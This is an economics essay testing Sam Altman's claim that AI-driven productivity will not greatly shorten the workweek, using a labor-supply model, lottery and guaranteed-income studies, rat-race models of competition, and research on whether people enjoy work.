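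The person keeps adding hours until the pay from one more hour is worth no more than the effort. That hour brings in w dollars, each worth c^(−σ), and costs ψh^(1/φ) in effort, so at the best choice

w × c^(−σ) = ψh^(1/φ).

Putting wh in place of c and collecting the terms in h gives

h^(σ+1/φ) = w^(1−σ)/ψ.

A 1% rise in the wage therefore changes hours by about (1−σ)/(σ+1/φ) percent, a ratio that economists call the elasticity of hours with respect to the wage. The denominator is always positive, so when wages rise, hours fall if σ is above 1, rise if σ is below 1, and stay constant if σ is 1.

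To see why 1 is the dividing line, suppose the hygienist's wage doubles and she keeps working 40 hours. She now spends twice as much, and an extra hour of work earns her twice as much. If σ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her as before, so the pay from an extra hour is worth the same to her and she has no reason to change her hours. If σ is 1.5, an extra dollar is worth 35% as much as before, so the pay from an extra hour is worth 71% as much and she works less.

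With σ at 1.5 and φ at 0.5, the elasticity is −0.5/3.5, or about −0.14. Doubling the wage would then shorten a 40-hour week to about 36 hours. Shortening it to 32 hours would require a wage about 4.8 times higher, which would take about 79 years if wages grew by 2% a year.

These values of σ and φ are only illustrative. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (2020), Boppart and Krusell fitted a broader family of models, which includes this one, to the slow fall in working hours since the nineteenth century. They used rough averages of 2% a year for productivity growth and 0.4% a year for the fall in hours, which give an elasticity of about −0.2. If φ stays at 0.5, σ has to be 1.75 to match. The income effect has therefore been only slightly stronger than the substitution effect.

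The table shows how much depends on σ, with φ at 0.5 throughout and a starting week of 40 hours.

| σ | Elasticity | Weekly hours after the wage doubles | Wage rise needed for 32 hours | Wage rise needed for four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.20 | 46 | Hours never fall | Hours never fall |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | Hours never fall | Hours never fall |
| 1.5 | −0.14 | 36 | 4.8-fold | 10 million-fold |
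| 1.75 | −0.20 | 35 | 3.1-fold | 100,000-fold |
| 4 | −0.50 | 28 | 1.6-fold | 100-fold |

As σ rises further, the elasticity approaches −1. At that limit, people want a fixed income and take every raise as time off, so a tenfold increase in hourly pay would cut a 40-hour week to four hours.

Altman's forecast that there will be no four-hour week "at mass scale" is safe in this model unless people are far more easily satisfied than they have been so far. The stronger claim in the headlines, that AI will not shorten the week by much at all, needs σ to be close to 1. At the historical value of 1.75 and 2% growth, the week would reach 32 hours in about 56 years. If AI made wages grow by 6% a year, it would take about 19. (The model takes it for granted that wages rise with productivity, which very capable AI could prevent.)

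### Do new products keep people at work?

Altman said on the podcast that "we always want more", according to 金融界's *AI难启每周4天工作制，OpenAI CEO奥特曼称生产力提升将催生新需求* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report. In the model, this is a claim about σ. If stores still sold only what they sold in 1930, a family with five times the income of a 1930 family would soon run out of good ways to spend it, and σ would be high. Air travel, air conditioning and new medicines gave people more to buy, so extra income loses its value more slowly and σ stays closer to 1.

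New products could also make all spending more worthwhile, whatever σ is. With σ at 1.5, the hygienist would keep working 40 hours a week if each doubling of her wage came with enough new products to make an extra dollar worth 41% more to her than it would be without them.

People have been inventing new things to want all along, which is a problem for the stronger claim. The period that Boppart and Krusell studied includes the arrival of cars, washing machines, television and smartphones, and hours per worker still fell. Their estimate therefore already includes the effect of new products. For the week to stop shrinking, AI would have to create new wants faster, relative to pay, than those inventions did. That could happen if, for example, AI led to expensive treatments that added years of healthy life. Many people would work long hours to pay for them, and few would feel they had bought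 enough. But in the remarks that reporters quoted, Altman gives no reason to expect wants to grow faster than they have before.

Some new products also make time off more attractive. A television, for example, makes a free evening worth more. In *Cheap Thrills* (2023), Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel studied the price of recreation, which has fallen over the last century along with working hours. Using data from OECD countries, they modeled how wages and recreation prices affect hours, and found that cheaper recreation can explain a large fraction of the decline in work. *Work Leisure Balance* (2023), an econlife blog post about the research, attributes one third of the increase in leisure to cheaper recreation and reports that the price of televisions has fallen a thousandfold since 1950.

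Recreation prices and working hours both fell for a century, but the two trends could have little to do with each other. In an earlier version of the paper, Kopytov and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of recreation prices with more detailed American data, using differences in the mix of recreation that people buy. This makes the link more convincing than the two long trends alone would.

Better entertainment raises ψ, which measures how much people dislike working, because they give up more enjoyable free time when they work. This can shorten the week even if σ is 1, so higher wages don't change hours. With φ at 0.5, doubling ψ shortens a 40-hour week to just under 32 hours.

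Altman is right that people keep finding new things to want, but some of these, like a new kitchen, take mostly money, while others, like a new video game, take mostly time. His argument works best if AI creates many wants for expensive things. If AI instead makes films and games that cost almost nothing, people could want more than ever and still prefer to work less.

The research on recreation also partly supports Altman's forecast. If cheap entertainment caused some of the historical decline in hours, higher wages caused less of it. Attributing a third of the decline to entertainment would shrink the elasticity from −0.2 to about −0.13, close to the illustration above. Higher pay from AI would then shorten the week more slowly, though AI might also shorten it by making free time more fun.

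### Why a windfall is different from a raise

Researchers have measured the income effect most directly by studying people who receive money without working for it, such as lottery winners. A prize makes time off easier to afford but doesn't change the winner's hourly wage, so an hour off still means giving up the same pay. Because there is no substitution effect, winners should cut their hours more than they would after a raise that made them equally well off.

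In the model, if a person gets a small extra income on top of their pay, each dollar of it lowers their earnings by σ/(σ+1/φ) dollars, or 43 cents when σ is 1.5 and φ is 0.5. For the same person, a 1% raise lowers hours by 0.43% through the income effect and raises them by 0.29% through the substitution effect, for a net fall of 0.14%.

If σ is 1 and φ is 0.5, a raise does not change the person's hours, but each dollar of windfall still reduces their earnings from work by 33 cents. So the fact that lottery winners work less does not refute Altman. At that φ, a drop in earnings of more than 33 cents per dollar won implies that higher wages would shorten the week, and a smaller drop implies that they would lengthen it slightly. The threshold varies with φ and is lower where people find it harder to change their hours.

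### Lottery winners

The largest study, *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017), used government records to follow about 201,000 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64. Some had savings accounts that paid prizes instead of interest, some subscribed to a monthly lottery, and some had won a place on a morning television show, where they drew a scratch ticket for a larger prize. People who buy more tickets win more often and may differ in other ways, so the researchers compared only players with the same chance of winning a given amount. Most prizes were small, but nearly 1,500 were worth at least a million kronor, or about $140,000.

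A prize of that size lowered a winner's annual earnings by about 5.5% and their working time by 1.3 hours a week, or 4%. Earnings fell almost at once and stayed lower for more than ten years. Cesarini and colleagues found no sign that winners changed employers or occupations more often. If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, shortening someone's week by eight hours would take a prize of about $860,000.

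Cesarini and colleagues estimate that lottery winners give up between 4 and 17 cents of lifetime earnings for each dollar they win, with the largest cuts among the youngest. Swedes also seem less ready to change their hours than the person in the illustration, since the study's estimates imply a φ of about 0.15. That puts the dividing line at 13 cents, inside the range for winners, which fits the researchers' own estimate that a higher wage has almost no effect on hours. This is good evidence for the stronger claim in the headlines because it suggests that Swedes would work about as much after a large raise as before it.

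However, a lottery does not change anyone's wage, so the researchers got this estimate from a model fitted to the lottery results. Winning also did not change the country's standard week or its usual retirement age of 65. In the past, working hours often fell when a whole industry or country changed its schedule, and a study of individual winners cannot show how much people would welcome such a change.

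Americans react more strongly. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) used tax records to study 90,731 people of working age who had won at least $30,000 in state lotteries. They compared winners with people who won in later years, whose earnings had followed a very similar path before the earlier group won. After winning, people earned about $3,800 less per year, a drop of 11%.

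Golosov and colleagues spread each prize over the years in which the winner was likely to use it, and found that an extra dollar in a given year reduced a household's earnings by about 50 cents. The household also paid 10 cents less in tax on its earnings, so it lost 40 cents of take-home pay and could spend 60 cents more. The model has no taxes, so 40 cents is the better figure to use in it. With φ at 0.5, that figure corresponds to a σ of about 1.3 and an elasticity of −0.1. Doubling pay would then shorten a 40-hour week to just over 37 hours, and reaching 32 hours would take more than a century of 2% growth. The results for American winners are therefore evidence that higher pay shortens the week, but very slowly.

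The difference between rich and poor lottery winners fits Altman's forecast less well. For every $100 of new wealth, the poorest quarter of households cut their earnings by $1.30 a year and the richest quarter by $3.10. Low-income winners used most of the money to buy more, while high-income winners favored working less over buying more. If people always wanted more things, the rich should have been at least as eager to spend. But these amounts are in dollars, and a surgeon gives up much more pay than a cashier by taking an hour off, so the richest winners may not have taken more hours off than the poorest.

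### A thousand dollars a month

Altman helped to fund one of the most detailed studies of what people do with extra money. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) examines a program that two nonprofits ran in Texas and Illinois, known as OpenResearch after the research group. The program randomly assigned 1,000 low-income people to receive $1,000 a month with no conditions for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month for comparison. Participants were between 21 and 40 years old when they joined. Their average household income was about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

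In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues report that people who received $1,000 a month worked 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Excluding the payments, their own income was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. According to time diaries participants kept on a phone app, leisure took up more of the freed time than any other activity. The researchers found no overall increase in education or improvement in job quality.

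The study concludes that free time gained value compared with the things people could buy as their incomes rose. In the model this happens after any windfall, even when σ is 1 and a raise would leave hours unchanged, so it need not contradict Altman's claim about wants. The size of the cut in earnings matters more for his forecast. Household earnings fell by about 28 cents for each dollar received, which is below the 33-cent line, and most of the money went on extra spending. If the model is roughly right, people like these would not work less if their wages went up, and might even work slightly more.

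The participants may have wanted more time off than this suggests. Before the larger payments began, 44% of those with jobs said they would prefer to work more hours or fewer, so many of them could not choose their schedule. Most of the reduction came from people who had no job, not from people who worked shorter weeks. A warehouse worker who wants Fridays off may have to choose between working five days and none, and most people in that position will choose five. The participants also knew the money would stop after three years, which made giving up a job risky. Permanent payments, or employers who offered a four-day week, might have led to a larger drop.

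Changes in the participants' well-being fit Altman's view that expectations rise with means. People who received $1,000 a month were more satisfied with their lives in the first year, but the difference was gone by the second, apparently because they had got used to the money. Yet they did not go back to work to earn more. The reduction in work grew during the study and shrank only toward the end, when more of them were looking for jobs and the payments were about to stop.

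Smaller programs have had different results. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, counts at least 122 American trials of guaranteed income between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points. A regular payment might help someone take a job by covering car repairs or child care. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients*, a September 2026 memo by the advocacy group Economic Security Project, goes further and argues that cash strengthens employment. It draws on more than 40 programs and reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of those it counted.

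The memo combines randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts, so some of the increase may have happened without the money. Many of the trials also paid much less than OpenResearch's. One in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for less than a year and had no significant effect on employment or hours. Trials with payments that small can show that people do not quit as soon as they get some help, but not how they would live if AI made them several times richer.

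Whether Altman's forecast holds depends partly on how the gains from AI reach people. If they come as higher wages, the substitution effect will offset much of the income effect, and the workweek will probably shrink slowly. If they come as regular checks, from the government or from shares in AI companies, an hour of work will pay no more than before, and people will have a stronger reason to cut back. In that case the American lottery winners are better evidence, though they too became richer while almost everyone around them did not. Taking Fridays off is less appealing to a winner whose friends are still at work than it would be if everyone had the day off.

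## Does competition with other people keep hours long?

Altman thinks people compare what they have with what everyone else has, and he said that this competition will not stop, according to 长江云新闻's *奥特曼回应AI提高生产力人却更忙了奥特曼称AI会让人越来越忙* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. On this view, a dental hygienist who gets a raise chooses her hours by considering what others have as well as her own pay and free time. If people mainly want to keep up with each other, a raise that everyone gets may leave them no closer to feeling they have enough.

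Economists call something a positional good if its value depends heavily on how it compares with what others have. Fred Hirsch coined the term in 1976. Robert Frank's *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) illustrates it with two choices. Most people say they would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 square feet than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of vacation while others get six than two weeks while others get one. Housing is therefore more positional than free time. Frank concludes that people work too much and spend too much on housing, because they give up free time to get ahead in housing, where rank matters more.

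People need not be envious to compete with one another. In his lecture *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, Frank (2004) gave the example of job candidates who buy expensive suits to impress interviewers. Once they all do, each has the same chance of getting the job as before but less money. Parents face a costlier version when good schools are in expensive districts. Frank and two colleagues compared 181 American school districts and found that mid-priced houses cost more where top earners were further ahead of the typical family, even after adjusting for typical income. Places that attract high earners may also be more desirable in other ways, so inequality may not explain the whole difference.

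### One house and two free Fridays

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the last house in the best school district, and whoever earns more will get it. They earn the same hourly wage, and each can work 40 hours a week or take Fridays off and work 32. The house is worth four points to either of them, and a free Friday is worth one. If they work the same hours, each has an even chance of getting the house, and that chance is worth two points.

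| | Ben works 32 hours | Ben works 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana works 32 hours** | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 1, Ben 4 |
| **Ana works 40 hours** | Ana 4, Ben 1 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

If Ben works 32 hours, Ana gets three points by working 32 and four by working 40. If he works 40, she gets one point by working 32 and two by working 40. She does better at 40 hours either way, and so does Ben, so they both work 40 and get two points each. Both would prefer the three points they would get if they both worked 32. The extra work doesn't improve either one's chance of getting the house, because there is still only one house and the odds are still even. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither can gain by cutting back alone, but a rule limiting both to 32 hours would make both better off.

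If AI doubles their hourly pay, the table stays the same. This is a strong argument for Altman's forecast, because AI could make almost everything cheaper without making everyone richer than their neighbors. But Ana and Ben work 40 hours only if half the value of the house exceeds the value of a free Friday. If AI tutors made every school about equally good, the house might be worth less than two points, and both would take Friday off. Better entertainment could have the same effect by making a free Friday worth more than two points.

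The race also depends on people caring less about their rank in free time than in goods. Frank accepts that if they cared equally about both, getting ahead in one would mean falling behind in the other, and there would be no race. In survey experiments for *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005), Alpizar and colleagues found that people do compare vacations, and that the absolute size of a house matters to them as well as its rank. This weakens Frank's sharp contrast between free time and goods. But rank still mattered less for vacations than for houses, and a race requires only that it matter less for free time than for what people buy with their pay.

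At the end of the nineteenth century, Thorstein Veblen thought people copied the spending of the rich more than their leisure because spending was easier for strangers to see. That difference may be smaller now that people post their vacations online.

### Long hours at law firms

Law firms offer some of the most direct evidence that competition between workers keeps hours long. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, studied how large firms decide which junior lawyers, known as associates, to promote to partner. Partners share the firm's income, so they want new partners who will work hard. They judge this partly by billable hours, the time an associate charges to clients. An associate who would prefer a shorter week therefore has a reason to hide that preference by working long hours. Landers and colleagues conclude that associates work inefficiently long hours. A firm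 that shortened its hours alone might attract the lawyers its partners least want to promote, so no firm has much reason to go first.

They drew their data from two firms, in a profession that records hours unusually closely. Rosenthal and Strange, in *Agglomeration and Hours Worked* (2006), looked for rat races across many occupations by comparing larger cities with smaller ones. Young lawyers averaged 50.32 hours a week in the larger cities and 48.26 elsewhere, while middle-aged male lawyers worked about the same hours in both. This fits a race for promotion, since most middle-aged lawyers have already been promoted or passed over. The published version reports that young professionals' hours are especially sensitive to the presence of rivals. It also notes that hard workers may choose to live in big cities and that professionals may be more productive there, either of which could account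 for some of the difference.

Nonprofessionals, however, worked shorter hours where more people in the same occupation worked nearby, which gives Altman's forecast less support. A cashier, for example, may have no partnership to compete for. Rivalry at work may therefore keep hours long mainly in careers where a few people win large promotions, and those careers would not include everyone in Altman's forecast.

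Even among lawyers, some of the extra work may serve a purpose. *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* offers another explanation for their long hours, which is that heavy workloads help firms find future partners sooner. If so, limiting hours would give associates more rest but also slow that search.

Many young lawyers would like to work less. WorkLife's *Gen Z lawyers grapple with work-life balance reality* (2024) reports that in a 2024 survey of more than 500 Gen Z associates by the recruiter Major, Lindsey & Africa, over half said they would take a pay cut for fewer billable hours. Partners, by contrast, mostly seem to think their hours are worth it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours*. Making partner may have made them happier with the work, or the people who stayed long enough to make partner may have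 liked it all along. The associates' answers fit a rat race better than they fit Altman's idea of secret happiness, though telling a survey they would take a pay cut is easier than risking a partnership by working less.

### Keeping up with the rich

Comparisons with people outside work can also affect who takes a job. Frank cites a study by Neumark and Postlewaite, which found that American women were 16 to 25% more likely to seek paid work if their sister's husband earned more than their own husband. In *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours* (2005), Bowles and Park examined whether a similar motive could explain why people in some countries work longer hours than people in others.

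In their model, people care about their own spending minus a fraction of what a richer group spends. In a simple version, a person's hours are

h = 1/δ + vC/w,

where δ (delta) is the burden of an hour's work, v is how strongly the person compares, C is the richer group's spending and w is the person's own hourly wage. Suppose people would work 32 hours if they made no comparisons, so 1/δ is 32. If v is 0.1 and the richer group earns 2.5 times as much per hour while working 32 hours, comparison adds eight hours and the person works 40.

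If everyone's pay doubles, that person still works 40 hours, because the richer group's spending doubles too. If only the richer group's pay doubles, the person works 48 hours. If only the person's own pay doubles, the person works 36 hours. In this model, Altman's forecast holds if the gains from AI go to everyone equally or mostly to the rich.

Bowles and Park tested the idea with data from ten rich countries between 1963 and 1998. They measured inequality by comparing pay at the 90th percentile with median pay. Annual hours were 3.4% longer when inequality was one standard deviation (a typical difference) higher. That is about an hour and twenty minutes in a 40-hour week. If their estimate is taken literally, the difference in inequality accounts for 59% of the gap in hours between the United States and Sweden in 1992.

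A correlation between countries is weak evidence that inequality causes long hours, because unequal countries may also have weaker unions or fewer holidays. Bowles and Park adjusted for lasting differences between countries, as well as for changes in unemployment, income and women's share of jobs. Adjusting for the lasting differences reduced the estimated effect by about two-thirds, so much of the correlation probably has other causes. The remaining effect could partly reflect the influence of hours on inequality. Bowles and Park found no independent source of variation in inequality that would settle this, although the previous year's inequality predicted hours about as well as the same year's did.

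People in unequal workplaces may also work longer because a promotion brings a bigger raise, whether or not they care what others have. Bell and Freeman proposed this explanation and found evidence for it in the United States and Germany. Bowles and Park respond that pay gaps between industries also predict longer hours, even though impressing a boss doesn't raise the average pay in a worker's industry. They think both explanations are probably partly right and may be impossible to separate.

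The longer history also shows that rivalry does not always keep hours from falling. *Doing the best you can*, a CORE Econ textbook chapter, charts ten countries from 1900 to 2000 and shows that annual hours were generally longer where the top 1% received a larger share of income. Inequality declined in many countries for much of that century, and hours fell. Even if Altman is right that people will always compare themselves with others, the resulting pressure to work long hours may depend on how unequal their incomes are.

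### Competition between firms

Hours can also stay long because firms compete, even if none of their employees care about rank. An insurer that gives its clerks Fridays off may lose customers to a rival that does not, so all insurers may keep the 40-hour week.

Unlike Ana and Ben's extra hours, this work does not cancel out, since customers get faster service or cheaper insurance. The clerks are customers too, and lower prices let their pay buy more, but they cannot choose to take that gain as a Friday off. This kind of competition best fits Altman's claim that competition drives the economy.

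Competition between people can also be productive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has criticized Frank's case for taxing the rich. It objects to his comparison of new hedge fund managers to latecomers in a crowded gold field, who mostly find gold that others would have found anyway. Frank had also said that a slightly more talented manager can add hundreds of millions of dollars to an organization's profits. If so, people striving to reach the top may create wealth as well as compete for it.

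Employers can also push hours beyond what even competitive employees want. In a model by Oh, Park and Bowles, comparison with the rich makes employees want to work more, but employers seeking the highest profit may choose still longer hours. Employees may then turn to unions or governments for a shorter week. In that case, long hours are evidence of employers' power as well as of human nature.

The remedy for long hours depends on who is competing. If associates at one law firm are competing with each other, a firm-wide rule on hours could help, though competition for talent may make the firm reluctant to adopt one. If insurers are competing for customers, a rule has to cover all of them, including any foreign insurers that sell in the same market.

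### Rivalry or secret happiness?

Altman gives two reasons why people will stay busy: rivalry and enjoyment. Both support his forecast, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether it is good news.

Suppose Ana and Ben like their jobs so much that a free Friday is worth minus one point to each. They still work 40 hours and get two points each. If both worked 32 hours, they would get only one point each, so the rule that helped them before would now make them worse off. Someone who saw only their timesheets could not tell the two situations apart.

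Asking them whether they want to work less might not settle it either. In the original example, Ana would refuse to cut her hours alone because she would lose the house, but she would gladly agree to a cut for both of them. Bowles and Park cite surveys in which a majority of workers preferred their current pay and hours to working less for less pay. They take this as a sign that people work roughly the hours they want. But people who work long hours because they are competing with each other could give the same answer. It would be better to ask whether they want everyone to work less and earn less.

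TechRadar combined Altman's two reasons by writing that he thinks people are big fans of competing with others. Some surely are, but parents bidding for a house near a good school may wish they didn't have to compete. If Altman's forecast comes true because of parents like these, their complaints about being busy will be sincere.

A common rule can use taxes instead of limiting hours directly. Frank favors higher income taxes on top earners to slow the spending that others try to match, while Bowles and Park suggest a consumption tax that falls more heavily on the rich. Frank also cautions that harm to others is not enough to justify a restriction, because the restriction may do more harm. If Ana values a free Friday at one point and Ben would give up a point to avoid having one, limiting both to 32 hours leaves Ana a point better off and Ben a point worse off. The case for a rule therefore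 depends on how many people are like Ana, how many are like Ben, and how strongly they feel.

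## Do people enjoy working as much as Altman says?

"People enjoy working" can mean that they feel good while they work, that they are glad to have a job, or that they want to keep their present hours rather than work fewer. These don't always go together. A night nurse may find most shifts tiring, be proud of her job, and wish she worked three nights a week instead of four. When Altman says people will complain about being busy but "secretly" be happy, he mainly means their feelings. His forecast for the workweek depends more on how many hours people want to work.

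### Mood at work

*Are You Happy While You Work?* (Bryson and MacKerron, 2013) used a smartphone app, Mappiness, to prompt people in Britain at random moments. They rated how happy and how relaxed they felt on sliders, then ticked what they were doing on a list of 40 activities. Nearly 21,000 people with jobs sent in 1.3 million responses, about 63 each, so the researchers could compare each person's mood at work with their mood at other times.

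On a scale from 0 to 100, people were about eight points less happy when they were working. The gap shrank to 5.4 points once the researchers accounted for what else people were doing, but only being sick in bed lowered happiness more, by 20 points. Waiting in line lowered it by 3.5 points and housework by less than one, while gardening raised it by nearly eight.

Most of the gap in happiness was associated with tension. When Bryson and MacKerron compared moments at which people felt equally relaxed, work lowered happiness by less than one point. People rated happiness and relaxation on the same screen, though, so a bad mood may have lowered both ratings. Tension matters for Altman's prediction that people will be "much busier" because busier jobs are often more tense.

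Work in the evening or at the weekend lowered happiness nearly 50% more than work during normal weekday hours. A person who likes the first 30 hours of work each week and dreads the last ten can enjoy working and still want a shorter week. The evening results fit that pattern, although people may work late mostly when something has gone wrong, which could also explain why they were less happy.

In *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (2004), Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues asked 909 employed women to reconstruct the previous day from memory and rate how they had felt during each part of it. According to Bryson and MacKerron's summary, working scored second lowest for positive feelings, just above commuting, and highest for negative ones.

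*Just how miserable is work?* (2019) gives a more favorable picture of work. Biskup, Kaplan and colleagues combined 59 studies and found that, on average, people felt as positive at work as away from it. Negative feelings were stronger at work, but only by 0.22 standard deviations, about the same as the difference between watching television and playing board games.

The answer depends largely on which feelings researchers ask about. People were more alert and interested at work, but also less happy and more frustrated. An accountant searching for missing money may feel all four at once.

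Biskup and colleagues also found that people rated work more favorably in the moment than a day later. In studies that prompted them during the day, people reported slightly more positive feeling at work than elsewhere, though the difference could be due to chance. They reported clearly less in studies where they reconstructed the day afterward. The researchers suggest that people fill in their memories with a general idea that work is unpleasant. If so, some people complain about days that felt fine at the time, which is close to what Altman expects. But the difference between the two methods became statistically significant only after the researchers excluded outlying studies. Memory also cannot explain the Mappiness results, since its users reported how they felt at the time.

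### Absorbed, but wishing to be elsewhere

The best support for Altman's claim that people "secretly" enjoy working comes from research on flow, an absorption in a demanding task so deep that people lose track of time. In *Optimal experience in work and leisure*, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre (1989) prompted 78 working adults at random moments for a week to report on their experience. The great majority of their flow came at work, yet they were more motivated during leisure. According to Shortform's *The Paradox Jobs Pose to Flow*, a summary of Csikszentmihalyi's account, people at work were more likely to want to be doing something else, even when they were in flow, while people at leisure were content to carry on even without it.

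Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre offered one explanation that is nearly the same as Altman's. They thought people judge what they want "by social conventions rather than by the reality of their feelings". On this view, a carpenter who has always heard that work is a burden will say he wants to go home even during one of the best hours of his week.

Engeser and Baumann (2014), in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*, were reluctant to accept this because, taken literally, it would cast doubt on what people report in any study of this kind. They also criticized the earlier researchers for measuring flow by counting every moment when a person rated both the challenge and their own skill above their personal average. Jobs usually involve more challenge and require more skill than free time does. And people asked whether they would rather be doing something else may compare their work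 with the best alternative they can think of, such as a date.

Engeser and Baumann therefore measured flow directly, with ten questions, and also asked how happy and satisfied people felt. They prompted 100 employees in Germany seven times a day for a week. The table shows average scores on scales from 1 to 7.

| Activity | Flow | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| All work | 5.28 | 4.92 |
| Routine tasks at work | 5.01 | 4.75 |
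| All active leisure | 5.20 | 5.45 |
| Sport and exercise | 5.52 | 5.67 |
| Creative hobbies, such as music or gardening | 5.72 | 5.68 |
| Passive leisure, such as television | 4.33 | 5.24 |

Work was far more absorbing than television and slightly more absorbing than active leisure overall, but people were happier during both. The employees therefore had a good reason to want to be elsewhere, and we need not assume that convention had misled them. Flow at work also did not make them happier afterwards, although the prompts came about two hours apart and could have missed a short lift in mood.

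The small advantage of work over active leisure disappeared once Engeser and Baumann accounted for how much people felt was at stake. This partly fits Altman's view that people want to be useful, since they seem to become absorbed in work that matters. But the questions about stakes also covered fear of making mistakes and failing, so people may have concentrated partly out of fear.

### What a job provides besides pay

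People can value having a job even if they don't enjoy the hours they spend at it. One reason may be that they dislike having nothing to do. In *Idleness aversion and the need for justifiable busyness* (2010), Hsee, Yang and Wang let volunteers either wait nearby or walk to a distant spot and back, and gave them a piece of candy either way. When both places offered the same candy, 32% chose to walk. When the candies differed, which gave people an excuse to walk, about 59% did, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Hsee teaches.

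The walkers were happier afterwards than the people who sat. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Paradox of Idleness* describes another version in which the researchers ordered some volunteers to walk and others to wait, and the walkers were again happier. People also expected to be happier if they were active, but they seem to have felt foolish walking for no reason.

This is good evidence for part of Altman's claim, because it shows that people can be happier busy than idle even when they did not choose the activity. A job gives people a reason to be active, much as the candy did. But the volunteers' alternative to walking was waiting with nothing to do, and few people would spend a free Friday that way. The activity also does not have to be paid work, or even useful. The British Psychological Society quotes a suggestion that governments could make idle citizens happier by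 having them build useless bridges.

Unemployment provides stronger evidence that people value their jobs. Earlier research that Bryson and MacKerron cite found that people who lose their jobs become much less satisfied with their lives and, unlike after most other setbacks, do not recover until they find work again. Lost income explains some of the harm, but researchers disagree about how much. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reviews other explanations. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job also gives people a daily structure, contact with others, a shared purpose, an identity and a reason to be active. Fryer put more weight on losing control over one's life. Unemployed people have worse mental health partly because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs, but losing a job also makes mental health worse.

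However, unemployed people do not necessarily have worse days. Knabe and colleagues found in 2010 that unemployment made people sadder, but that they made up for this by spending more of the day on things they enjoyed. They were still dissatisfied with their lives, so life satisfaction and daily mood should not be treated as the same measure.

If a job does so much for people, it matters how many hours they need to work to benefit. Kamerāde and colleagues used a British survey that followed nearly 85,000 people of working age between 2009 and 2018 to measure how each person's mental health changed when their hours did. They scored mental health from 0 to 36 using a questionnaire about symptoms such as anxiety and poor sleep.

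Unemployed men who moved into a job of eight hours a week or less gained 1.1 points, compared with 1.8 for those who moved into a job of 36 to 40 hours. Women gained 0.9 points in the shorter jobs and 1.2 in the longer ones. The estimates for jobs with very short hours are imprecise, and the researchers concluded that the number of hours made little difference once a person had a job. Among people who already had a job, no length of workweek was clearly best.

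However, men who had been outside the workforce, for example because of illness, showed no clear gain in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours a week, and women's life satisfaction rose clearly only at 20 to 24 hours. Kamerāde and colleagues think these exceptions may be partly explained by British rules that take away welfare benefits from people who work more than 16 hours. They also adjusted for household income, so their result does not mean that someone would be content living on one day's wages.

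Altman's four-hour workweek falls in the study's shortest category. People with enough income from elsewhere could apparently work that little and keep much of the mental health benefit of a job. Kamerāde and colleagues propose sharing out paid work so that everyone has some, even if that means the fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted. Their results support Altman's belief that people will still want to be useful, but weaken his case that this will lead them to work a full week.

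### How many hours people want

Pollsters can get very different answers about working hours from the same person. Take the dental hygienist who earns $1,600 for a 40-hour week. A pollster could offer her Fridays off in any of these ways:

| Question | Keep Friday as a workday | Take Friday off |
|---|---|---|
| Same pay for fewer hours | 40 hours, $1,600 | 32 hours, $1,600 |
| Less pay for fewer hours | 40 hours, $1,600 | 32 hours, $1,280 |
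| Fewer hours instead of a 25% raise | 40 hours, $2,000 | 32 hours, $1,600 |

She would accept the first offer if she valued a free Friday at all. She might refuse the second because she has rent to pay. The third gives her the same week as the first, but she has to turn down $400 to get it. She could accept it even after refusing the second, since she could still buy everything she buys now.

Most surveys cited in the debate over shorter weeks use one of the first two questions. Schawbel's survey held pay constant, and its results count against Altman. The surveys that Bowles and Park cite offered less work for less money, and their results seem to support him, though the same people might want a shorter week at full pay and refuse one at lower pay. Many young lawyers told a recruiter they would accept a pay cut to work less, but lawyers at large firms can afford one more easily than most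 people.

The question about giving up a raise tests Altman's forecast best, but a worker who has never had the extra $400 may not know how quickly she would get used to it.

Another common question is whether people would keep working if they won a fortune. People who say yes value their job for more than the pay, but their answer doesn't show how much they want to work, since someone who would keep only one shift a week would also say yes. Most of the Swedish lottery winners kept working, for slightly fewer hours.

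Kamerāde and colleagues give two reasons to distrust such answers. People may be wrong about what is good for them, and most have so little control over their hours that the question is hypothetical. The first reason supports Altman's view, because workers who think they want Fridays off might be no happier with them, but workers who think they are content with 40 hours could be just as wrong. People who already work short hours have at least tried them. In *Shorter Working Week and Workers' Well-being and Mental Health*, a later paper from the same project, such workers said they chose short hours largely because they wanted more freedom and autonomy. But they are also the people most likely to enjoy short hours, so others might enjoy them less.

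### Does Altman generalize from good jobs?

TechSpot doubted that people in "soul-crushing, monotonous, depressing jobs" would turn down shorter hours at the same pay. Altman has spent much of his career among company founders, who choose their own projects and can become rich from them. If he assumes that everyone feels about work as founders do, he will overestimate how much other people want to work.

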